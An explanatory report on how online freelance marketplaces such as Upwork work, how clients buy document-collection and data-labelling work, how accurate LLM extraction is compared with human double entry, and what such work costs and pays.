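# Online freelance marketplaces, outsourced data work and AI

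## How an online freelance marketplace works

An online freelance marketplace is a website where clients, who may be people or firms, hire self-employed workers, called freelancers, to do jobs remotely. The client and freelancer are often in different countries and usually never meet. Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer.com are well-known examples. Clients hire freelancers for software, design, translation and bookkeeping, and also for simpler work such as finding documents, copying figures from them into a table, or labelling examples for AI systems. The marketplace provides the search, the contract, the payment system and a record of how each side behaved on earlier jobs, and it takes a share of the payment.

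Large language models, the systems that read and write text in products such as ChatGPT, can now do some of the jobs that clients used to post on these marketplaces. The companies that build the models also buy a great deal of human work, because they need people to write, check and grade the material they use for training and testing.

Upwork is the easiest marketplace to describe in detail because it is publicly traded and must publish its accounts. It grew out of a merger between two older sites, Elance and oDesk, and covers more than 130 categories of work, from administrative support to AI projects.

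### One hourly job, from posting to rating

Suppose a small firm in Ohio wants someone to clean up a customer list, and expects the job to take about twenty hours at $10 an hour.

The firm writes a job post or has Upwork's software draft one from a sentence or two. It can then wait for applicants or look for them itself. On the free Basic plan, a client can invite up to 30 freelancers per post, according to Upwork's *Flexible pricing that scales with your business*, and the company's AI assistant, Uma, also invites people it ranks highly. Since August 2026, clients have not needed to visit the site. Upwork (2026) told investors that outside AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out many-step tasks by themselves, can now draft a post or search for workers for a client.

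Freelancers who want the job send proposals, each with a rate. On Upwork, they must spend tokens called Connects to bid, and can also spend them on advertising, according to the company's *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it filed with US regulators. Upwork's software ranks the proposals. The client reads them beside each applicant's profile, which lists past jobs, hours billed, total earnings and comments from earlier clients. This profile is most of what a client knows about a stranger on another continent.

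The client picks a freelancer and sends an offer. Once the freelancer accepts, they log their hours with Upwork's time tracker. For years, the company's desktop app has taken a screenshot about every ten minutes and counted keystrokes and mouse clicks, so that a client who has never met the worker can check that the hours are real. Clients can now also read an AI-written summary of the week's work before they approve the bill.

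Each Sunday, the freelancer bills for the week's hours, and Upwork adds the amount to the escrow funds it owes freelancers the same day. (Escrow is money that a third party holds until both sides have done what they agreed.) Upwork usually collects the client's money over the next several days and covers the gap with its own cash. When the job ends, the client and freelancer can rate each other. The client leaves a public comment, which appears on the freelancer's profile, and a private one that the freelancer does not see. Future clients rely heavily on these ratings when choosing a freelancer.

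### What the client pays and the worker receives

Upwork charges both clients and freelancers. Freelancers pay between 0% and 15% of their earnings. Upwork sets the percentage for each contract, shows it before the freelancer bids, and does not change it once the contract begins. According to Upwork's annual report, the percentage depends on supply and demand for the type of work. Contracts from before May 2025 keep a flat 10% fee, and Upwork still uses 10% in its worked examples.

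Upwork publishes different figures for the client's fee. The fee is 5% on the standard plan in the annual report, but "up to 7.99%" in the help centre. The pricing page has both numbers, in alternative versions of the same answer, which suggests that Upwork is testing different prices on different clients. Upwork charges 3% to eligible US clients who pay from a bank account, and 10% to clients on the Business Plus plan, which adds hiring tools for larger customers.

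For each $10 of agreed pay, the arithmetic runs as follows.

| Client's fee and freelancer's fee | Client pays | Freelancer receives | Upwork keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% and 0% (the cheapest ordinary case) | $10.30 | $10.00 | $0.30 |
| 5% and 10% (a typical case) | $10.50 | $9.00 | $1.50 |
| 7.99% and 15% | $10.80 | $8.50 | $2.30 |
| 10% and 15% (Business Plus) | $11.00 | $8.50 | $2.50 |

The client also pays a one-time charge to open a contract. Upwork's *Contract Initiation Fee* puts it at $0.99 to $14.99, depending on factors such as the type of contract and the client's history. On the Ohio firm's $200 job, it adds 5 to 75 cents per $10. On a $10 job, the charge could exceed the price of the work, which gives clients a reason to bundle small tasks into one contract.

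Under a 2026 offer described in Upwork's *Get a reduced Marketplace fee as an active client*, Basic clients pay no marketplace fee for six months on contracts in data entry, customer service, or project management and market research that started between 9 April and 28 August. These clients pay $10 for every $10 of work, plus the opening charge. A company does not usually waive its fee on its best-selling services, so the offer may be a sign of low demand for such work, though one promotion is weak evidence.

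The table also understates what Upwork takes overall. In 2025 its marketplace revenue was 18.7% of the money that passed through the site, up from 15.4% in 2023, while a 5% fee and a 10% fee add up to only 15% of agreed pay. The rest comes from Connects, advertising, memberships, currency conversion, the more expensive plans and interest on customers' balances. Freelancers pay a good part of this, even on bids they lose.

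### Fixed-price jobs

The client and freelancer can instead agree on a fixed price for a finished result, which makes screenshots unnecessary because the client isn't paying by the hour. Before work starts, the client pays into escrow either the full price or the price of the first stage, which Upwork calls a milestone. The freelancer receives the money when the client approves the work, and Upwork offers a dispute process if the client refuses.

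If a job takes longer than planned, the client pays for the extra hours on an hourly contract, while the freelancer works them unpaid on a fixed-price contract. If our freelancer instead uses a language model to finish the twenty-hour list in five hours, an hourly contract pays $50 instead of $200, before fees. A fixed-price contract still pays $200, or $40 an hour. Freelancers who are good with AI tools therefore have reason to prefer fixed prices, at least until clients learn how long the work now takes and offer less.

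When a freelancer refunds a client under either kind of contract, Upwork returns the fee it charged the freelancer on the refunded amount but keeps the client's marketplace fee.

### Four channels for buying data work

An AI developer that needs 50,000 labelled sentences could post the job on Upwork. It has at least three other options, which differ mainly in how much of the hiring and supervision the developer does itself.

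A microtask platform, such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, splits work into tasks that take a few seconds or minutes and pays per task. The client writes instructions, sets a price and sometimes entry requirements, and accepts any eligible worker. A labelling vendor sells finished labels. It recruits and trains the workers, checks their output and invoices the developer. More recently, firms such as Mercor have specialised in finding doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write hard questions for AI models or grade the answers.

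| Channel | Who selects the worker | Who manages the work | Who pays the worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open marketplace | The client, from proposals and profiles | The client | The client, through the marketplace |
| Microtask platform | Nobody individually; software admits anyone who meets the client's requirements | The client, by written instructions and by accepting or rejecting results | The client, per task, through the platform |
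| Labelling vendor | The vendor | The vendor's supervisors and software | The vendor, out of what the developer pays it |
| Expert-recruiting firm | The firm, which screens applicants; sometimes the developer has the last word | The firm or the developer, depending on the project | Usually the firm, often by the hour |

Online marketplaces and outsourcing vendors overlap. Upwork runs a managed service for large companies through its subsidiary Lifted, which engages the workers, invoices the client and takes responsibility for the result, much as a vendor would. Some freelancers also pass work on to others, so a client who hires one person on an open marketplace may get a small team working behind a single account.

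Pay statistics need to be read differently depending on whether the work was arranged through an open marketplace or a vendor. On an open marketplace, a researcher can often see what the client offered and what the freelancer accepted. With a vendor, the developer knows what it paid the vendor and the worker knows what they received, but often neither knows the other figure.

### How many workers there are, and where

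Nobody counts online workers directly. Labour force surveys tend to group them with other self-employed people, tax records rarely separate them out, and the platforms treat detailed figures as commercial secrets. The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (Datta, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the most ambitious attempt at a count, estimates that there are between 154 million and 435 million online workers, or 4.4% to 12.5% of the world's labour force.

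The two ends of that range come from different methods. For the lower figure, the team collected the number of registered workers on each platform. They found this number online for about 60% of platforms and used a statistical model to predict the rest from web traffic. Workers hold accounts on an average of 1.83 sites, so the team divided the total by 1.83 to estimate the number of people. The result excludes China and counts everyone who ever signed up, including those who never worked.

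The estimate of 435 million online gig workers comes from an online survey of internet users in 17 low- and middle-income countries. Datta and colleagues received 7,015 complete responses, 956 of them from online gig workers, and extrapolated that share to the world. The total includes people who work only a few hours a month. They classed 132.5 million as "main" gig workers, but the threshold is fairly low. Under the World Bank definition, someone who works online 20 hours a week qualifies if little more than a quarter of their income comes from that work. Casilli (2023), in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*, pointed out that online gig work includes both freelancing and micro-tasking.

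Earlier estimates differ greatly from the World Bank's, mainly because they counted different things. Kässi, Lehdonvirta and Stephany (2021), whose work the World Bank team reviews, found 163 million accounts on 351 platforms. Allowing for people with several accounts, that is 89 million individuals. Only 8.6% of the registered users, or 14 million, had ever completed work. The World Bank's figures are higher partly because the team searched harder for regional platforms in languages other than English, and partly because the market grew during the pandemic.

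The 14 million figure, though old, is probably the better guide to the scale of trade between clients in rich countries and freelancers abroad. A survey of internet users picks up a great deal of local and occasional work, and a sample of 956 gig workers in 17 countries is a small base for a world total. Registration counts are also misleading. Upwork advertises more than 18 million freelancers, but the value of all services on its platforms in 2025 was $4.0 billion. That is about $220 per registered freelancer for the year, so most of those accounts must earn nothing.

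In a survey of 2,400 people, Upwork (2026) found that 38% of skilled US knowledge workers freelance, up from 28% a year earlier. That figure covers freelancing of any kind, whether or not a website arranged it. The sample excludes anyone at or below the administrative level, so it would leave out a person who does data entry for a living.

Location is easier to establish because marketplaces record where both parties live. In 2025, US clients bought about 71% of the work on Upwork by value, and US freelancers did about 25%. Freelancers in India and the Philippines had the next largest shares. At least 46% of the money therefore went from US clients to workers abroad, even if US freelancers worked only for US clients.

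An independent study, *The polarisation of remote work* (Braesemann, Stephany and colleagues, 2021), shows a similar pattern in 1.8 million jobs on one large platform between 2013 and 2020. Demand came mostly from cities in North America, western Europe and Australia. Workers in five countries (India, Pakistan, the Philippines, the United States and Bangladesh) carried out more than half of the projects, and workers in ten countries carried out over two-thirds. These shares of projects aren't directly comparable with Upwork's shares, which are measured in dollars, because hourly pay varies several-fold between countries.

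The work also clusters within countries. In poorer countries, the capital region had on average more than 15 times as many projects per head as other regions. In the richer group, which also included large emerging economies such as India and Brazil, it had about three times as many. Braesemann and colleagues found more projects where education and internet connections were better, and concluded that remote work does not simply go to the places where labour is cheapest. Clients also need workers who have the right skills and can get online.

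Upwork's business has stopped growing. Its volume was $4.1 billion in 2023 and $4.0 billion in both 2024 and 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, volume was $966 million, down 4% from a year before. Upwork (2026) counted 763,000 active clients that quarter, meaning clients who had spent anything in the previous twelve months, which was also down 4%. Volume fell to $914 million in the third quarter. There are fewer clients, but they are buying bigger jobs, and the average active client now spends a record $5,418 a year. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, attributes part of this change to simpler work moving to automation. But the company also chose to pursue larger customers over the same period, so its totals alone don't show how much of the change each explains.

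### Concepts for reading the evidence

A worker's reservation wage is the lowest pay at which they will accept a job. It depends on what else they could do with the time and on the fees and unpaid work involved in getting the job. A freelancer who will not work for less than $5 an hour must charge at least $5.56 if the marketplace takes a 10% fee. If she also spends an hour writing proposals for every four hours she bills, she needs $25 for those four hours, or $6.25 an hour after the fee, so she must charge $6.94. Differences in reservation wages are one reason the same remote job can pay differently in different countries.

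AI is a substitute for a kind of work when it lowers demand for that work, and a complement when it raises demand. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on the labour market, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) give the examples of self-checkout machines, which replace cashiers, and autopilots, which make pilots more valuable. It is often hard to predict which a new tool will be. If AI halves the cost of translating a website, each site needs less of a translator's time, but many more firms may decide to translate theirs. Demand for translators depends on which effect is larger. The outcome can also differ within a trade, for instance if clients drop beginners and keep specialists to check the machine's output.

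Researchers use AI exposure scores to predict which occupations AI could affect. They break an occupation into tasks, judge whether current AI could do or greatly speed up each one, and calculate the share of tasks that qualify. An occupation with 20 tasks, 12 of them within AI's reach, scores 0.6. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that exposure tends to be higher in well-paid occupations, and that 5.5% of jobs in high-income countries are highly exposed, compared with 0.4% in low-income ones. They also caution that the scores measure technical feasibility and leave out cost, law and whether anyone adopts the tool. A high score doesn't show whether AI would replace workers or make them more productive, and scores become outdated as models improve.

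To find out what actually happened, many economists use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected group over the same period. Here is an invented example. Before a new AI writing tool appears, clients post 100 writing jobs a week; a year later they post 70. It is tempting to blame the tool for all 30 missing jobs. But over the same year, postings for work that the tool cannot do fell from 100 to 90, perhaps because the economy slowed. The estimate subtracts that general decline:

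(70 − 100) − (90 − 100) = −30 + 10 = −20

So the tool cost 20 writing jobs a week, and other causes account for the remaining 10.

This holds only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. Suppose writing jobs were already declining and would have dropped to 80 anyway. The true effect is then a loss of 10, half the calculated loss of 20. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without the tool, so they usually check whether the two groups moved together in the months before it appeared. A match supports the assumption but doesn't prove that the groups would have continued to move together.

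Freelancers and clients can move between categories on a marketplace, which makes it harder to estimate a tool's effect by comparing affected jobs with unaffected ones. If clients save money on writing and spend it on more design work, postings in the supposedly unaffected group rise, and the estimate overstates the damage. If the tool slowly spreads into the comparison jobs, postings fall in both groups and the estimate is too small.

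## A document-collection job, from posting to finished dataset

Document collection means finding records, obtaining copies and entering their contents in a table. On Workana, a Latin American marketplace, one client wanted a freelancer to visit Florida court websites every week, search for new probate and eviction filings, and enter seven items from each, including the case number, the property's address and the tenant's name. Freelancers also advertise this service, as in the Fiverr listing *I will do data entry and property research of county clerk records*, whose seller reports processing more than 650,000 county and property documents in an earlier job.

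Whoever does this work has to find the right document, copy facts from it, and sometimes code them, which means making a judgement, such as whether a town's budget raises taxes. Copying is far more reliable than interpretation. *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research* (Garza, Williams and colleagues, 2023) pooled papers from 1978 to 2008 that had measured mistakes in medical research data. The error rate was 0.29% when one person typed values from a form, and 6.57% when staff had to pick the facts out of patients' medical records.

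### Projects that describe their methods

One unusually well-documented job is a transcription of the *American Medical Directory*, a printed register of US doctors. For *The American Medical Directory Panel*, Dahl, Li and colleagues (2026) wanted the 1912 and 1921 editions as a dataset, so they paid a vendor, Paradigm Data Services, to type the entries. Two workers typed each entry independently and a checker settled the differences. The vendor finished in 2022 and charged €14.70 a page for 2,242 pages, or €32,957 in all, part of which went to the workers. A page of the 1921 edition holds about 118 entries, so each entry cost roughly 12 euro cents, including both typings and the check.

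*WebGPT* (2021), an OpenAI project, trained a language model to answer questions with a web browser, using examples of people doing the same. Ten Upwork freelancers supplied about a quarter of the data, and 46 contractors from the labelling vendor Surge AI supplied the rest. OpenAI paid by the hour and began with a paid trial of a few hours, in which researchers checked the work by hand. Contractors also judged which of two answers was better. The researchers did about 100 of these comparisons and agreed with the contractors 74% of the time, while the contractors agreed with one another 73% of the time. Clients can expect much more disagreement over judgements like these than over dates and totals.

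Upwork freelancers can also supply documents they already own. For *Remote Labor Index* (2025), a test of AI agents, researchers recruited 358 of them and bought 550 past projects for $15 to $200 each, then reviewed every brief and file for suitability.

Researchers have also used microtask platforms to collect local records. In *Prospects for Online Crowdsourcing of Social Science Research Tasks*, Schmitt-Sands and Smith trained Mechanical Turk workers to look for policies on local government websites. In *Crowdsourcing Reliable Local Data*, Sumner, Farris and Holman (2020) argued that paid crowds can supply data on local politics that would otherwise be costly and rarely updated. The United States has about 90,000 governments, nearly all of them local.

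### The instructions and the paid trial

Suppose a researcher wants the current budgets of 2,000 small US towns and counties. Each is a PDF somewhere on the local government's website. The researcher needs ten facts from each budget, or 20,000 in all. Freelancers can copy eight of the ten, such as total spending, property tax revenue and the date of adoption. For the other two, they have to judge whether the budget raises taxes and whether it relies on reserves.

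The instructions should specify in advance what counts as finished work. *UpBench* (2025), a test built from 322 Upwork jobs, notes that posts commonly contain acceptance rules such as file types, numerical thresholds and formats. For this job, the client should define each fact, give its units and show a completed example. Freelancers should save a copy of every budget and enter its web address and the page number beside each fact. They also need separate codes for "budget not found", "fact not stated" and "illegible", because an empty cell could mean any of these.

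A time limit keeps workers from spending hours on one bad website. For *Engaging with immigrant students' voices in the school environment*, a study of school policies, researchers spent no more than about 20 minutes on each school's site. The example uses the same limit and assumes an average of nine minutes per site.

The client then completes 100 records personally. Ten serve as a paid trial, and the client mixes the other 90, unmarked, into the main job. Twelve applicants each do the ten trial records, which takes about two and a half hours, and the client keeps the best six.

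Research teams have run similar trials on Upwork. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) drew 14 applicants and paid $35 for a trial batch of 15 documents, which eight applicants passed. The regular rate was $1.75 per claim, or about $30 an hour, so the trial paid slightly better than the job. *SQuALITY* (2022), a collection of story summaries, hired the top third of writers after a paid interview task. *RELATIO* (2021) sent 20 sample items to the first five applicants and hired the first three to return them, a quick method that selects for speed as well as accuracy. All three had answered correctly.

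Without a trial, the client has to rely on profiles and price. *Tendem* (2026), which hired Upwork freelancers to compare with its own service, preferred the cheapest candidate with a job success score above 80%, or a promising newcomer.

Finding a document and copying facts from it work better as separate tasks. If two freelancers each look for a town's budget and one downloads last year's, all ten facts may differ, and the client can't tell a typing mistake from a wrong document. One person should find and save the file, and two others should copy the facts from it. Both could still copy accurately from the wrong budget, so they should confirm the town's name and the year before they start.

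### Double entry and known answers

Double entry means that two people enter the same facts without seeing each other's work, and a third person looks at the document wherever they differ. If each makes mistakes on 1% of facts, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on about 2%:

0.01 × 0.99 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0198

Both will be wrong about the same fact only once in 10,000, and even then they will usually have typed different things.

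Garza and colleagues put the error rate of double entry at 0.14%, about half the single-entry rate of 0.29%. If two people each made mistakes at the single-entry rate and those mistakes were unrelated, both would go wrong on fewer than one fact in 100,000. Real double entry does worse than this. The two rates come from different sets of studies, which may explain part of the gap. People also make the same mistakes because of things like a smudged digit or an ambiguous instruction, and the person who settles differences can choose the wrong answer.

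Double entry is still better than the obvious alternatives. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, a study of drug trials against parasitic worms, recommends it over single entry, reading aloud and checking by eye, however skilled the typist is. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that up to 2.12% of double-entered values at four sites were wrong at first, and 0% after correction. The 0% doesn't account for cases where both typists entered the same wrong number, because checkers only looked at entries that differed.

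Known-answer items can catch shared mistakes, because the client compares each freelancer's work with an answer key. The client needs a fair number of these items, since a freelancer who gets 5% of facts wrong has a 36% chance of getting 20 known facts all correct (0.95 to the power of 20), but less than a 1% chance with 100. In the budget job, each of the six freelancers would copy about 30 of the 90 hidden records, which contain about 300 known facts. The client can also see which of the ten facts freelancers most often get wrong and rewrite the instructions for those facts.

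The known items have to resemble the work. For *WEIRD ICWSM* (2024), 188 people on the research platform Prolific extracted facts from academic papers, such as the authors' countries and the source of the data. The researchers had every paper done twice and included two attention checks, which told participants to choose "Casablanca" as their favourite city and "Colombia" as their favourite country. Only 38.2% of participants extracted the information accurately, and the researchers ended up validating everything by hand. Passing an attention check shows that someone read a sentence, but it is little evidence that they can find a figure in a long document.

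### How accurately LLMs find and extract facts

In a recent comparison of people and machines, Dahl and colleagues tested five automatic methods against the directory project's double-entered human transcription. The best single method for finding entries was a program, written by AI coding agents, that used fixed rules to split the scanned text into fields. It recovered about 97% of the entries in the human version. Google's gemini-2.0-flash, which read the page images as well as the scanned text, recovered about 94%. Merging the two results raised the share to about 98%.

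Google withdrew that model in June 2026, and newer ones would probably do better. The human transcription contains an unknown number of mistakes, so these percentages measure agreement with it, not accuracy. Even professional transcription services guarantee only 99% accuracy, and only for clear handwriting, according to *Unlocking the Archives* (2024).

The machine's mistakes came in groups because the directory prints a town's name once, above all its doctors, so one missed heading can put a whole list of people in the wrong town. In the 1921 edition, the Gemini method matched the human version on the city for only 86% of entries, compared with 96% for the rule-based program. A typist who misreads a birth year usually gets only one cell wrong. Grouped errors damage a dataset more, but they are also easier to spot.

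Other tests have produced lower scores when the facts were spread through an article. *Evaluating a Customized Version of ChatGPT for Systematic Review Data Extraction* (2025) reported that the model agreed with human extractors on 91% of items in one review of health research and 89% in another. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR* (2026), AI-assisted extraction got only 73% of items right, while about 13% were wrong, 5% incomplete and 8% missing. Cost figures were wrong a quarter of the time, so errors may also be common in a job that collects budgets.

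LLMs also omit information. *CroissantMiner* (2026) used LLMs to fill in standard dataset descriptions from the papers that introduced the datasets. In one sample, incomplete answers were the most common error, at 13 of 30 cells. The system left one field empty although the dataset's paper named both Upwork and a custom data-collection platform. A blank is less harmful than an invented number because a person can see that it needs checking.

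A client can sometimes check the output without an answer key. *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs* (2025) describes a way to do this for an Indian state's budget PDFs. Budgets print totals, so if the departments' figures don't add up to the printed total, a person or program has misread a number. This check won't detect that the whole document is from the wrong year.

All these measurements begin after the document has been found. Finding it on a small government's website is harder to score, and there is less evidence of how well AI does it. Local News Matters' *A Playbook for Newsrooms* (2026) describes how staff used to copy races and ballot measures from county PDFs "bit by bit". The newsroom has been trying to automate this across 13 Californian counties, but the second instalment reports that there is still no easily standardised way to get results from county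 sites to a newsroom. An agent that works well on one county's site may therefore fail on another's.

### The cost, three ways

The client in the budget example could use freelancers only, an AI agent only, or an AI agent followed by people who check its work. The table below gives the freelancers' hours, assuming that an online search by either people or AI finds 1,700 of the 2,000 budgets and that phone calls and emails produce another 140. These 1,840 budgets are 92% of the total, the same share as in *State Laws Matter When It Comes to District Policymaking*, for which trained staff used the same methods to obtain policies from 368 of 399 school districts.

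| Step | Assumption | Freelancers only | AI first, people check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid trial | 2.5 hours each for 12 applicants, or for 6 if AI goes first | 30 | 15 |
| Searching websites | 9 minutes for each of 2,000 records | 300 | 0 |
| Phone and email | 15 minutes for each of 300 missing records | 75 | 75 |
| Copying and coding | 6 minutes for each of 1,840 records, by two people | 368 | 0 |
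| Settling differences | 2 minutes each for 5% of facts | 31 | 0 |
| Checking the AI's answers | 3 minutes for each of 1,840 records | 0 | 92 |
| **Total hours** | | **804** | **182** |

The three minutes allowed for checking each record are half the time copying takes. In the customised ChatGPT study, extraction took less than 14 minutes per article including human review, 22 minutes less than by hand. A small randomised trial from 2026, *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews*, found a smaller time saving. People took 27.5 minutes with an LLM and 34.5 without one, and the difference was not statistically significant. If the trial's ratio applied here, checking would take nearly five minutes per record, and the job would need about 50 more hours.

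Recent job adverts suggest three possible wages. OnlineJobs.ph's *Real Estate Research Assistant* (2026) offered $6 an hour on a Philippine site for research in US county records. JobSpider's *Courthouse Data Research Collector (DeedCollector.com) Job* (2026) offered 35 cents per accurate record, or about $14 an hour at 35 to 45 records an hour. Bernalillo County's *Abstractor/Title Researcher* (2026) listed $18.60 to $26.50 an hour for a local government employee in New Mexico, with a midpoint of about $22.50.

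The remaining assumptions are that the client pays a 5% marketplace fee on top of wages, values their own time at $40 an hour, and spends 60 hours on the job if they use only freelancers or only AI, or 70 if they use both. The agent's assumed cost is 50 cents per record. Dahl and colleagues paid only about 3 cents a page for automatic transcription, but they already had the pages, while an agent may open dozens to find one budget.

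The assumed error rates are 5% of facts for the AI and 1% for double entry. The 1% allows for the two coded facts, which are harder than the eight copied ones. Garza and colleagues cite research from other fields in which human inspectors missed 16% to 30% of errors. If checkers missed 30% of the AI's errors, they would reduce its error rate from 5% to 1.5%.

| | Freelancers only | AI first, people check | AI only |
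|---|---|---|---|
| Cost at $6 an hour | $7,470 | $4,950 | $3,400 |
| Cost at $14 an hour | $14,220 | $6,480 | $3,400 |
| Cost at $22.50 an hour | $21,390 | $8,100 | $3,400 |
| Records obtained | 1,840 | 1,840 | 1,700 |
| Wrong facts in those records | 184 | 276 | 850 |

Using AI first is cheaper than using freelancers alone at any of these wages. Freelancers alone would be cheaper if their pay fell below about $2.14 an hour. At $6 an hour, they would also be cheaper if the agent cost more than $1.76 per record, which is possible if the websites are awkward to use and the client chooses an expensive model.

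The client's own time accounts for $2,400 of the AI-only bill and the agent for $1,000, so comparing processing fees alone would be misleading. The same is true of the directory project. Dahl and colleagues estimate about €75 in machine charges against €32,957 for the human transcription, a ratio of 439 to 1, but the €75 leaves out engineering and review. A few days of a researcher's time would cost many times €75.

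Whether to pay for checking depends on what a wrong fact costs the client. Suppose it is $5. At $6 an hour, checking the 1,700 budgets found online costs $1,030, including the trial and the client's extra time. It removes 70% of the AI's errors among 17,000 facts. If the AI's error rate is *e*, checking is worthwhile when

17,000 × 0.7 × *e* × $5 > $1,030

or when *e* is above 1.7%. If the error rate is very high, too many mistakes get past the checkers, and it becomes better to use freelancers throughout. The same calculation at the other wages gives these limits.

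| Hourly wage | Checking pays if the AI's error rate is above | Freelancers alone are better if it is above |
|---|---|---|
| $6 | 1.7% | 12.5% |
| $14 | 3.1% | 31% |
| $22.50 | 4.6% | 52% |

At the 9% to 11% disagreement found in the ChatGPT study, the client should use AI and checkers at all three wages. At the 27% failure rate in the health economics study, a client paying $6 an hour should go back to double entry by people, while one paying $14 should still start with AI. The upper limits are probably too high, because checkers would need more than three minutes to repair a record full of mistakes. If a wrong fact costs only $1, the lower limit at $6 an hour rises to 8.7%, and many clients could reasonably skip checking.

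Low wages therefore make human checking more attractive, even as AI removes most of the hours that the same freelancers would have worked.

Clients can save more by checking only doubtful cases. *Lessons learned developing and using a machine learning model* (2021) describes software that transcribed 2.3 million handwritten occupation codes with 97% accuracy and sent 3% to people. This works only if the software's confidence scores predict its mistakes well, so clients also need to check a random sample of the high-confidence answers.

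Some clients now leave the use of AI to the freelancer. One client, in a 2026 posting listed in Upwork's *Find the Best Data Collection Jobs*, wanted someone "familiar with AI" to handle spreadsheets. Another, in Upwork's *Web Scraping Program for County Website*, wanted a Python program to collect the data and received 20 to 50 proposals.

### Registry counters and phone calls

The 300 budgets missing from the web account for 75 of the 182 human hours in the AI-first version. Some governments never posted the document, and some will release it only to a person who asks. The MIT Election Data and Science Lab's *Inside 2024 Precinct Project* describes how the lab's staff go through county websites one by one when a state doesn't publish precinct results. They contact local offices only as a last resort, to avoid burdening election officials.

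A client who skips these calls loses 7% of the sample and biases the rest, because the missing places tend to be alike. *The U.S. COVID-19 County Policy Database* reports the most trouble with rural counties, where policies were often undocumented or websites out of date. A dataset of only the budgets that are easy to download would overrepresent larger and richer places.

Visits are often unnecessary. For *Will web-based research suffice when collecting U.S. school district policies?*, researchers collected documents in 2006 by web search and by post, and visited some districts in three states. The visits produced additional documents in only one instance. However, some court files and old deeds are available only on paper or on a terminal in the clerk's office. Other sites require a local account, a fee or proof of identity. An AI agent can draft the request, but a person may still have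 to go to the counter, sign for the copy and photograph it.

Since February 2026, a website called RentAHuman has offered to let AI agents hire people for such errands. *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* (Becher, 2026) lists deliveries and in-person verification among the site's services. The company's profile at the start-up investor Y Combinator mentions data collection for AI and robotics firms. In principle, an agent that cannot find a town's budget online could post a job for someone near the town hall.

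Most of the hiring on the site seems to come from people. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited the listings visible on 31 May. Of 779 genuine tasks, all but one on RentAHuman, 676 came from accounts labelled human and 72 from accounts labelled as agents or bots. Those 72 came from 20 displayed names, and the labels can't show whether a person was directing the agent. Clients had already cancelled 404 of the 779 tasks. The listings don't show how many people completed the work and were paid. The reporter in Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing.

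A worker on an errand like this may have to give up some privacy to get paid. YeckehZaare found that 48.5% of the tasks required physical action, 37.1% a photograph as proof and 30.9% proof of identity. For a budget from a town hall, a photograph of the document should be enough proof.

### Invented entries and other failures

A freelancer paid per record can make up a plausible number instead of opening a slow PDF, and an LLM can produce one without anyone intending to deceive. The page number and saved copy make either easy to detect. Bidders sometimes offer similar evidence themselves. In Freelancer's *Digitize Printed Numeric Records*, one applicant for a transcription job promised a log of every verified entry with its web address.

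Pay rules affect how careful people are. *Transforming Redaction* (2024) reproduces a job post from a client who wanted 150 people to black out sensitive words in PDFs. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, with a penalty for each mistake. Speed bonuses are risky when the client can't see most errors. Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush but rewards slow work.

People who check AI output may approve it without really checking it. To detect this, *WebIE* (2023) planted errors in machine translations during a pilot and looked at whether workers corrected them. The budget client can do the same by changing some of the AI's correct answers before the checkers see them. A checker who approves a planted error has probably approved real ones too.

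A freelancer who passes the trial may do little of the remaining work if they hand it to a helper, or to an LLM without telling the client. The client can detect a drop in quality by spreading items with known answers through the whole job, but can't tell from them what caused it. If a helper does the work well, the client may never find out, which matters mainly when the documents are confidential or the contract forbids sharing them.

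Public records often contain personal data. In Upwork's *Data Scraping Specialist Needed*, a 2026 posting about unsold land in Texas, the client asks for owners' names and mailing addresses from "lawful public-record sources". Each address may be public, but a table of thousands is much easier to misuse. The freelancer also keeps a copy unless the contract requires its deletion. The Florida client's list of tenants facing eviction is even more sensitive. Collecting town budgets avoids most of this problem if the client doesn't also collect officials' private details.

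A website's terms may also forbid automated copying, even if its records are public. A program or agent that opens thousands of pages can break those terms and slow the site for other users. The client should read the terms before posting the job, ask the office for a bulk file where one exists, and tell freelancers in writing which sites they may not scrape. The client may still be responsible when a freelancer runs the program.

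## Who labels data for AI, and what they are paid

Data labelling, or annotation, means attaching judgements or categories to text, images, audio or a model's answers to train or test an AI system. In 2021, OpenAI sent passages about sexual abuse, hate speech and violence to be labelled in Nairobi by workers who took home $2 an hour or less. As of late 2026, some firms advertise more than $100 an hour to lawyers, doctors and scientists who can write questions that a model gets wrong.

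These figures aren't directly comparable, because the Kenyan one is take-home pay for a salaried shift and the later one is an advertised rate that leaves out any unpaid time.

### The companies between developer and worker

A developer usually buys labels through another company, and often through several. AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by a US union and a labour advocacy group, gives the example of GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary whose raters check Google's products. GlobalLogic employs some raters itself and gets others from at least seven staffing firms. Two people can do the same rating work for different employers, and one may get paid holidays while the other gets neither paid holidays nor sick pay.

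Recruiting professionals can involve just as many companies. Josh Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 workers for *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, an article for The Verge and New York Magazine. One of them, a writer he calls Katya, answered a LinkedIn advert from Crossing Hurdles that led her to Mercor. Mercor sold the data its workers produced to a developer that managers called only "the client". Its contracts forbid workers to name the client even if they find out who it is. An employee of a GlobalLogic subcontractor told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that such secrecy also hurts workers' CVs, because they can't describe their work.

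### Sama's work for OpenAI

OpenAI trained GPT-3, a model that preceded ChatGPT, on text scraped from the internet, and it sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist remarks. To filter out such remarks before ChatGPT users saw them, OpenAI needed a separate AI system trained on examples that people had labelled. From November 2021, OpenAI sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama, a San Francisco labelling vendor with workers in Kenya, Uganda and India.

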